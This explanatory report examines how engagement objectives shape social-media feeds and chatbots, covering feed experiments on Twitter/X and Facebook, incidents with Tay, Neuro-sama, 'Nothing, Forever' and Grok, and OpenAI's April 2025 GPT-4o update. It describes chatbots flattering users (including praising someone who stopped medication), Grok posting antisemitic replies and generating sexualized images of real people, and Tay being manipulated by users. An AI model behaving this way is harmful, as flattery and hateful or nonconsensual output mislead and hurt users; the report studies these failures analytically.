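Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to build an alternative "stated preference" timeline for each participant. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets from the two feeds as 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the timeline, with ties broken at random.

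The alternative feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' opinions of the two sides were not significantly different after reading one feed than after reading the other.

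A platform that asked users what they wanted might therefore give them a calmer feed in which they rarely encountered anyone who disagreed with them. Earlier work on Facebook found, by contrast, that stated preferences reduced exposure to the user's own group, but it defined groups by race or religion. People may favor their own political side more deliberately than they favor their own race or religion.

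The drawback might be smaller in practice. The alternative timeline drew on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility toward the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more of their own side. That version no longer follows stated preferences alone, because it adds a judgment that hostility is bad even when readers don't mind it.

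### Which accounts gain visibility

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalyzed the same Twitter data, counting accounts instead of tweets. They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. In the chronological feeds, 94 of these 376 people saw a tweet from Elon Musk, who had bought the company four months earlier. In the engagement feeds, 179 did. The Associated Press reached 52 people in the chronological feeds but only 12 in the engagement feeds. Other news organizations saw similar drops, while several political provocateurs reached more people.

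Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, even in the feeds of Democrats. To find out why, Efstratiou and colleagues compared 2,667 accounts on several characteristics at once. Accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating tweets, meaning tweets likely to stir up conflict, or if Musk had replied to or retweeted them. After these factors were controlled for, right-leaning accounts had no advantage, but left-leaning accounts still had a disadvantage. Posting about politics also reduced visibility when the degree of agitation was the same, so the ranking appears to have favored conflict rather than political content in general.

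These results are correlations. A language model labeled the agitating tweets, and its labels matched one researcher's judgments only moderately well. The link with Musk is also hard to interpret. His replies may have brought accounts an audience, he may have replied to accounts that were already rising, or the company may have favored its owner's circle in some other way. If the company did favor them, part of the apparent effect of an engagement objective has a different cause.

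*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared users who had Twitter's ranked feed with the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. In six of seven countries, the ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Canada, the gain was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The data come from 2020, before Elon Musk owned the company, so his ownership can't account for this tilt to the right. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

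### Switching X's algorithm on and off

An audit records what a feed contains at one moment. To learn how a feed affects people, researchers have to assign them to different feeds and follow them over time. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment took place in summer 2023, around the time Twitter was renamed X. The researchers did not need the company's cooperation because X let users choose between the two feeds.

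Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. One switched the algorithm on for some chronological-feed users, and the other switched it off for some algorithmic-feed users. Each compared the people who switched with similar people who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
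|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

People who had the algorithm switched on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. The shifts occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The feed did not increase affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party. This is compatible with the Twitter audit, which recorded how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, because irritation at a tweet may fade within the day.

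Some participants also installed a browser extension that let the researchers see which posts the algorithm selected. News organizations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists was higher in the algorithmic feed (27%, compared with 22%), as was the share from entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, though some of those likes came from the algorithm having already shown the posts to many people.

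The algorithm also changed whom people followed. Users who had it switched on were more likely to start following conservative activists. Posts by conservative accounts were afterwards 60% more common in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the activists they had followed. When the algorithm was turned off for people who had used it before the experiment, they kept following the same kinds of accounts and their opinions did not change.

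The case is mixed on the three tests. X ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the algorithmic feed increased engagement, at least by users' own reports. The experiment tested the ranking as a whole, so nobody can tell whether the political posts or the extra entertainment kept people on the site. The company's owner also may not have considered a conservative shift unwanted.

### Why Meta's experiments found no change in attitudes

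Three years earlier, academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, had run much larger experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

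In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. A related experiment, outlined in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, removed all reshared posts from users' feeds. Facebook's data scientists had blamed reshared posts for spreading anger, but political attitudes stayed the same without them, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

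Meta's experiments and the X experiment conflict less than they seem to. Neither found an effect on affective polarization over the period it covered, although a later trial did change it by moving hostile posts up or down X's feed. Both found that switching the algorithm off did not change opinions. The only X result without a counterpart in Meta's work is the effect of switching the algorithm on, which Meta did not test because its participants were already using the algorithmic feed. If the algorithm influences people partly through the accounts they choose to follow, removing it later would not undo that influence.

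That explanation is plausible but not proven. Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for people who had previously chosen a chronological feed. These people were somewhat older and better educated than the other participants, and followed news more. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the gap between the two experiments, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways nobody measured. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning newly registered users to one feed or the other.

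The platforms also differ in that X in 2023 was full of political argument, while political news was a small part of what people saw on Facebook. A chronological feed on Facebook changed several things at once, and the drop in uncivil content may have offset the rise in untrustworthy content.

Both sets of experiments changed the feeds of a small fraction of users while everyone else's stayed the same. The Polish party that turned negative did so because of the ranking that most Facebook users had, so a user with a chronological feed would still have received its attacks. If engagement ranking changes what everyone writes, people in both arms of an experiment read the result, and the comparison shows no difference. The null results are therefore strong evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's attitudes, but much weaker evidence about what would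 happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

### Letting the rankings respond to a whole audience

Researchers studying this kind of effect need an environment where one person's behavior changes what the next person sees. D'Ignazi and colleagues built one such environment, a news site where highlighting an article could raise its popularity far more than clicking on it.

In the first stage, 432 people saw the articles in a fixed, random order. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article of ten had roughly 2.2 times the chance of the bottom one, other things being equal. People with strong views on either side highlighted about half of the articles they opened, while moderates and centrists highlighted 30–40%.

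Then 1,534 new participants used live rankings. One version ranked articles by clicks alone and gave everyone the same list. The other gave heavy weight to highlights and kept separate lists for left, center and right. In the second version, left- and right-leaning users clicked on the most extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist articles were near the top of the shared list, at an average position of 2.4, but averaged 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's. Readers in the center behaved almost the same in both versions.

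Facebook's 2018 change also combined a higher reward for active responses with more weight on a user's own circle, so the experiment suggests one way the change could have promoted partisan material without anyone intending it. In simulations, separate lists increased polarization more than the highlight reward did. The evidence from human participants is weaker than their number suggests, because people using the same list influenced one another. Each combination of topic and version had only three independent lists, too few for a significance test at the list level.

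In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to five years of retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets, then simulated replacing its recommender with a chronological feed for all users. Retweets fell slightly, users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different sources overlapped more in every simulated month. An experiment on individual users would not detect this change in overlap.

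The result depends partly on the model's assumption that the recommender shows people what similar users have retweeted. That assumption calls for caution, since Efstratiou and colleagues found in the Twitter data that people with the same politics had more accounts in common in the chronological feed than in the engagement feed, presumably because users choose to follow their own side. The simulation also holds fixed what politicians and news outlets posted, so it leaves out the kind of adaptation the Polish party described.

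### Choosing posts and writing them

All of these systems choose among posts that people have written. Twitter's software changed how many angry tweets each user saw, but a feed can show an insult only if one of the candidate posts contains one. A chatbot writes its own replies, so an engagement objective can lead it to produce something that no person has ever posted.

Human authors adapt to a ranking only by noticing what works and deciding to do more of it. Facebook's researchers recorded Spanish party staff saying that they "try not to" attack opponents but that "you use what works". The staff could have accepted a smaller audience instead. When a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, the training changes what the chatbot writes without any author deciding to change it, and the change can affect conversations with every user.

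Optimizing for engagement may also reward different behavior in feeds and chatbots. An insult on a public feed can draw replies from the people it attacks as well as from those who enjoy it. A private conversation usually has no third party, and a chatbot that insults its user may just lose them. Agreement and praise are more likely to keep that person talking, and a chatbot can fit them to what the user just said, while a feed can only select from posts written for a wider audience. The finding that engagement ranking selects anger on Twitter is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot trained for engagement will become angry.

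Feeds and chatbots also call for different research methods. An outsider can collect a user's ranked feed and a chronological feed from the same accounts at the same moment, then compare them. Chatbots have no equivalent setting, so researchers have to compare successive versions of a product or train models themselves. Most of the conversations they would need to examine are also private.

Faults can also be harder to correct in a chatbot than in a recommender system. Facebook could set the weight of one emoji to zero without changing the rest of its formula. A trained chatbot has no single number for flattery that a developer can reduce, and in April 2025 OpenAI dealt with a flattering model by restoring an older one.

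## Incident reports on public bots: Tay, Neuro-sama, "Nothing, Forever" and Grok

Some chatbots answer users on a social network or perform on a live stream, where anyone can watch, so an outrageous reply can attract people who were not part of the exchange. Journalists can document what such a bot posts much more easily than what its owner gained, so in almost every case there is little evidence on whether the behavior raised engagement.

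### Tay and "Nothing, Forever"

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The company wanted it to engage and entertain young adults through playful conversation, and advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist remarks, some of which repeated what they had typed, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologized and attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

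Microsoft built Tay to engage users, but it clearly did not want the offensive posts that resulted, since it withdrew the bot despite the attention it was getting. Nobody can say whether those posts led more people to talk to Tay, because the bot was online too briefly to show what normal use looked like.

"Nothing, Forever" was a computer-generated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that a small company, Mismatch Media, streamed around the clock on Twitch, a live-streaming site. By early February 2023, thousands of people were watching at once. On February 6, the main character delivered a stand-up routine that included transphobic remarks, and Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks. Mismatch Media said it had switched to an older OpenAI model because its usual one was failing, and had wrongly believed that OpenAI's moderation system was checking the output. The company brought the show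 back in March with more safeguards.

The show had this audience before the offensive remarks, and lost access to it when it was suspended. If the makers' account is right, a technical fault caused the remarks and engagement had little to do with them, although a script that calls for stand-up comedy gives a model more chances to make jokes at someone's expense.

### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama is an AI streamer that appears on Twitch as an animated girl. It began in 2018 as a program that played the rhythm game osu!, and its creator, a programmer who goes by Vedal, later gave it a voice, a character and the ability to answer viewers' chat messages. According to Morrissy's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment*, it became popular in December 2022 because it could beat skilled human players at osu! while holding a conversation.

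In a stream on December 28, the bot answered a question about the Holocaust with "I'm not sure if I believe it". Al-Sibai's *Cutesy AI Live Streamer Goes Off the Rails, Denies Holocaust* reports that the bot also said women's rights do not exist and recommended that someone throw a fat person in front of a trolley because "he deserves it".

Vedal, the bot's creator, told the gaming site Kotaku that the controversial remarks arose because the bot "tries to make witty and comical remarks" about whatever viewers type. If that is right, the behavior came from a reasonable goal combined with an audience that liked to test the bot. Viewers could choose what it joked about, and some would choose the subject most likely to get it into trouble. But outsiders could not check this interpretation, because Vedal had not disclosed which language model the bot used. Language models of that period also produced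 false and offensive statements when nobody had asked them to be funny.

Vedal said he had been strengthening the bot's filters since the first few streams, and that the improved filters would keep it from discussing the Holocaust at all. He also said that he selected its training data by hand to reduce bias, and that a team of people moderated the chat and checked what the bot said. In January 2023, after he had described these changes, Twitch banned the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct. Vedal said he was unsure which remark had prompted the ban and planned to appeal.

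The bot's biggest successes came later, including a Twitch record for a "Hype Train" that its viewers set on January 1, 2025. In a Hype Train, a channel's audience pushes up a shared meter by buying subscriptions and sending tips. Tubefilter reports that the train reached level 111, beating the previous record of 106, and brought in 84,904 subscriptions and about 1.2 million Bits, Twitch's currency for tips. As many as 16,000 people watched at once, and the channel had nearly 700,000 followers. Tubefilter estimates that Vedal earned more than $200,000 from the event.

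The order of events suggests that offensive remarks did not make Neuro-sama successful. The bot was already attracting attention for its osu! play when it made the Holocaust remark, and it set the record two years after Vedal had filtered such remarks out. If viewers had come mainly for offensive statements, the filters should have driven many of them away.

A weaker version of the idea could still be true. Press coverage of the remark and the ban may have introduced the bot to people who then stayed for other reasons. The filters also did not make the bot bland, and milder mischief may still be part of its appeal. Kotaku's reviewer thought its mixture of long harmless stretches and occasional edginess resembled a human streamer's. Telling these possibilities apart would require the channel's viewing figures from the winter of 2022–23, to see whether more new viewers arrived after the controversial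 clips than after the gaming ones, and how many of them came back.

Vedal wanted an audience, as any entertainer does, but there is no sign that he trained the bot on audience figures. His account of the early filters suggests that he did not want the remarks, though he gave that account only after the scandal. Twitch also discouraged offensive remarks, because a two-week ban leaves a channel with no live audience. Twitch did not own the bot, so it could impose a ban without worrying about the bot's success, whereas X and Grok belonged to the same company.

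### Grok in July 2025

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and by 2025 also owned X. Users can tag Grok's account in a post on X, and it replies in public. On July 8, 2025, the account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being prompted on the subject. xAI disabled the replies that evening. Musk, who had announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, said it had been "too compliant to user prompts".

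xAI gave a fuller explanation later that week, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A software update on the night of July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. To find the cause, staff ran what engineers call ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behavior stopped. They blamed three passages, which told Grok:

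- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" to make its response engaging, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to match the tone became harmful in hostile threads, where it called for a hostile reply. That reply then became part of the thread, so the next person to tag Grok gave it something even more hostile to match.

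Companies have rarely named an instruction to be engaging as a cause of hate speech, and ablation is a proper causal test. The admission is still less informative than it looks, because xAI did not publish the test results and only one of the three passages mentions engagement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much effect that line had on its own. Telling a model to be engaging also differs from optimizing it for a measure of engagement, because the model can follow the instruction by writing interesting replies, whether or not anyone responds to them.

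The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* finds the explanation flimsy and traces the episode to Musk's efforts to build his own politics into Grok. It notes that a new version, Grok 4, searched for Musk's own posts when users asked about immigration, abortion or the Middle East. Musk's request for "divisive facts" fits that reading. The two explanations are compatible, since an owner who wants a politically provocative bot may also expect it to be popular. But if the political aim was the main cause, Grok might have posted much the same material without an instruction to be engaging.

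xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published Grok's new system prompt. The revised prompt tells Grok not to engage directly with users who seem to be manipulating or provoking it. It also says that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if evidence supports them well. The company thus dropped the tone-matching and kept a more careful version of the edginess.

No public figures show whether the posts increased activity on X. Some users complained about the fix and asked for "MechaHitler" back, so part of the audience enjoyed it, but a few complaints aren't enough to tell how large that part was. xAI disabled the account within a day and apologized for the Nazi content, which suggests it didn't want the behavior, but somebody at the company had written the line about not being afraid to offend. This is a case of management inviting a mild form of a behavior and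 getting an extreme one. IT-Online reports that the European Commission asked X that September for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts.

### Sexualized images in the winter of 2025–26

#### The push for active seconds

Of these cases, the second Grok scandal has the best evidence of an engagement objective. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), a Washington Post investigation from early 2026, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. After Musk left his government role in May 2025, he spent much of his time at xAI trying to make Grok more popular. Two people told the newspaper that in meeting after meeting he promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

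xAI originally told staff to skip sexual material when labeling data, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By summer it had dropped that rule for at least some teams, and one employee said the team working on Grok's audio regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations. Staff who labeled data had already received a waiver warning that the work could cause psychological stress.

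xAI also released companion characters whose instructions the newspaper obtained from the Grok website's source code. The best known, Ani, had orders to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Instructions for another character called for a connection that leaves users "wanting more right now", and a third set suggested a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. These were products working as their makers had specified, so they are evidence of what the company was aiming for rather than of a goal gone wrong.

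Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let people make sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. A June post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. In December, xAI built its image-editing tools into X for anyone with an account.

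#### How many images

The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that requests to alter photos of real people surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

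The newspaper analyzed 525,000 of these images, using one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualized, which implies just over 3 million in total. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children.

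The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither group could tell from an image whether the person shown had consented, and the center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, whatever the pose. Even with these uncertainties, the number far exceeds anything on earlier sites. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos.

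#### Whether the images brought in users

Several measures of activity rose at the same time. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The app also climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten free apps in Apple's store. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that X had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

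These figures are consistent with the images attracting users, but other factors could also have contributed. A free editing tool had just reached everyone on X, its owner was advertising it, and the scandal had made it news around the world. Some people probably downloaded the app to edit ordinary pictures, or because the scandal made them curious.

Grok was also growing before the scandal. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gives its US market share as 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December and 17.8% in January 2026, from data by the research firm Apptopia. The share therefore rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points a month through 2025 and by 3.8 points in the month of the scandal. An analyst at Emarketer suspected that promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. (The shares given for Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini add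 up to 100% in both Januaries, so Apptopia seems to be comparing only those three.)

None of these figures measures "user active seconds", the metric Musk was reportedly promoting. Downloads and market share are poor measures of how long people talked to the chatbot, and requesting an edited picture may take only a moment. But each of the 4.4 million images began with somebody using the product, so the behavior certainly increased image requests, though its effect on other use is unclear.

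#### What the company changed

xAI's restrictions came in stages. On January 8 it limited image creation by Grok's account on X to paying users, which reduced the number of images considerably. Critics said this merely charged for the abuse. On January 14 the company announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, for paying users or anyone else, in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

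The separate Grok app and website were either harder to change or a lower priority. The company said it would also block such images in the app where they were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make them there after the announcement. In February, Reuters found that the chatbot was still producing them. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of one American elected official, still available on Grok's website in June.

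Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected. In November 2026 the company still blamed misuse, saying that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to abuse the tool, and that sexual content involving minors and explicit images made without consent had no place on its products.

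#### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026, and several other countries started investigations. The main proceedings were still unresolved in early December:

- **European Union.** The Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26. As it announced in the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok on its network. None of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a risk, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.
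- **Britain.** The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January. By October it was deciding whether X had met its legal duties on illegal content, as reported in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It had narrowed the case after X tightened its age checks for pornography.
- **France.** Musk did not appear for questioning in April. The Paris prosecutor then handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, his companies and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).
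- **United States.** California's attorney general opened an investigation. On November 23 Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, as well as any profits from the conduct.

SpaceX bought xAI in February. As it prepared to go public, it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

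#### Did the company want it?

Virginia's attorney general argues that for these companies weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", a way to push a lagging product to tens of millions of people. Paris prosecutors said in a statement that the controversy itself may have been generated on purpose to raise the value of X and xAI, as reported in eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. No court has ruled on either claim.

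Whether xAI wanted the behavior depends on the kind of image. It openly wanted to allow some sexual content. It marketed a "spicy" mode, and Musk said Grok would allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults in the United States. It is less clear whether xAI wanted Grok to undress real people. The company eventually banned this on X, but only after its staff had warned about it and Musk had joined the trend of bikini pictures. He first responded to the altered images by laughing, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, and he praised X's growth while they were spreading.

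There is no public evidence that anyone at the company wanted Grok to make sexual images of children. But X's own safety teams had warned that the tools could produce them, so it is difficult to call the result unforeseen. The company did accept some loss of activity when it restricted the tool in January. That would be good evidence of what it wanted if it had acted voluntarily, but governments were already threatening or imposing penalties. In February an xAI executive told staff that Grok had made 6 billion images in 30 days and boasted that this was six times a figure Google had reported for its own tool.

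The link between the metric and the images also depends on the accounts of former employees, who say xAI relaxed its rules on sexual content as part of a drive for users. Their accounts make the connection plausible, but no published document shows anyone at xAI weighing user active seconds against a particular safeguard, as Anna Stepanov's memo does for Facebook's engagement measure. A small safety team and a rush to release features could have caused the same failure without the metric.

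### Limits of case reports

#### Notorious cases

Journalists write about a bot when it is both offensive and widely seen, so offensiveness and popularity can look connected even when they aren't. Suppose there are 1,000 public bots, a fifth of them say offensive things, and one in ten becomes popular whether or not it offends anyone.

| | Popular | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 20 | 180 |
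| Inoffensive | 80 | 720 |

The press covers the 20 offensive, popular bots in the top left corner. A reader who knows only about those bots may conclude that offense attracts an audience, although in this invented example it has no effect. To find that out, the reader would also have to count the 180 offensive bots that nobody watched and the 80 inoffensive ones that became popular.

Even for Grok, a systematic sample gives a very different impression from the incident reports. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 public interactions with Grok on X between August 15 and November 17, 2025. This was after the antisemitic posts and before the surge in sexualized images. About 51% of the interactions were requests for information, 22% were fact-checking, 13% were requests for opinions or advice, and 12% were creative. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views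 after 48 hours.

In the last week of August, users tagged Grok in more than 7.1 million posts. Grok answered about 62% of requests over the whole period, and at that rate it would have posted more than 4 million replies that week. The great majority of replies got almost no views, so an audience can encourage bad behavior only through the few that spread. Mei and colleagues sorted the interactions by what users wanted from Grok, so their sample can't show whether those few are offensive more often than the rest. They also could not retrieve view counts for the 15% of replies that disappeared within two days.

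#### No comparison group

Nobody outside X knows how many people would have used Grok in January 2026 if it had refused to undress anyone. The 72% rise in downloads compares January with December, and the two months differed in many other ways. Neuro-sama's record has the same weakness. The channel grew after Vedal strengthened the filters, but it might have grown faster or slower without them.

xAI restricted free users a week before paying ones, the X account before the app, and some countries before others. With the company's logs, an analyst could use these differences in timing to check whether activity fell where the images stopped and held steady elsewhere. An A/B test would be better, but no company could ethically let a randomly chosen group generate such pictures. Flattery is easier to study this way, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on its GPT-4o update before releasing it.

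#### Attention and lasting use

Monthly downloads of Grok fell from more than 20 million in January 2026 to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic figures cited by Social Media Today. A download by someone who deletes the app the next day counts the same as one by someone who uses it for years, but daily use also fell. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reported, using Similarweb data, that Grok dropped from second place worldwide among chatbot apps by daily users in January to fifth in April, and that its daily users on phones declined from 13.9 million in March to 12.2 million in April.

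Few people were paying for Grok either. In a survey of 260,000 Americans, 0.174%, or about 450 people, paid for it in the second quarter, according to Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026).

Usage may have declined because the restrictions removed what some users came for, which would mean that the images had been attracting users. Or the publicity may have worn off while competitors improved. In June, two former employees told the technology site The Information that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult content, including pornographic images and role-play, Herald Business reported. If they are right, sexual content helped Grok keep an audience as attention from the scandal faded. Much of that content may be lawful material that xAI was happy to provide, so its popularity does not show that the images of real people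 also helped keep users.

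## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a company's own account and the reporting on it

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, is better documented than any of the public bots' failures, because the company described its own A/B test and journalists later interviewed its staff. Users began complaining about absurd flattery as soon as the update came out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their examples. In one, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

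### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI published a short statement that week and a longer one on May 2. The short one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had wanted to make the chatbot's personality more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer one explains how the update passed the company's review.

When OpenAI prepares an update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

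Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published how much weight each signal had, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.10 lower than a frank one, while signals based on users' approval score it 0.20 higher. Two proposed changes each move 10% of the total weight from the primary signal to the approval signals.

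| Version | Weight of primary signal | Net advantage of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.04 |
| With either change alone | 70% | 0.3 × 0.20 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.01 |
| With both changes | 60% | 0.4 × 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.10 = +0.02 |

Engineers who tested each change separately would find that training still favored the frank reply. The combined model would nevertheless learn to flatter.

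Before launch, OpenAI ran safety tests and automated tests of the finished model's abilities and chat behavior. Experienced staff also had long conversations with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The company then ran an A/B test on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their usage patterns. None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the release process.

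The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The only contrary evidence was that some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of accuracy would do well in both the training and the test.

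OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the longer statement, the company promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
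- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its other automated tests and its A/B tests;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for how they should behave;
- let volunteers try some versions before launch;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

In the short statement, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on users' ratings. In August 2025 OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback, but it did not describe the change. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

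Georgetown Law noted in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. There is some public evidence of closer monitoring. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, in June 2025, less than a week after its release, because automated tools had detected more flagged content. OpenAI did not say in the notes whether those tools would also detect flattery.

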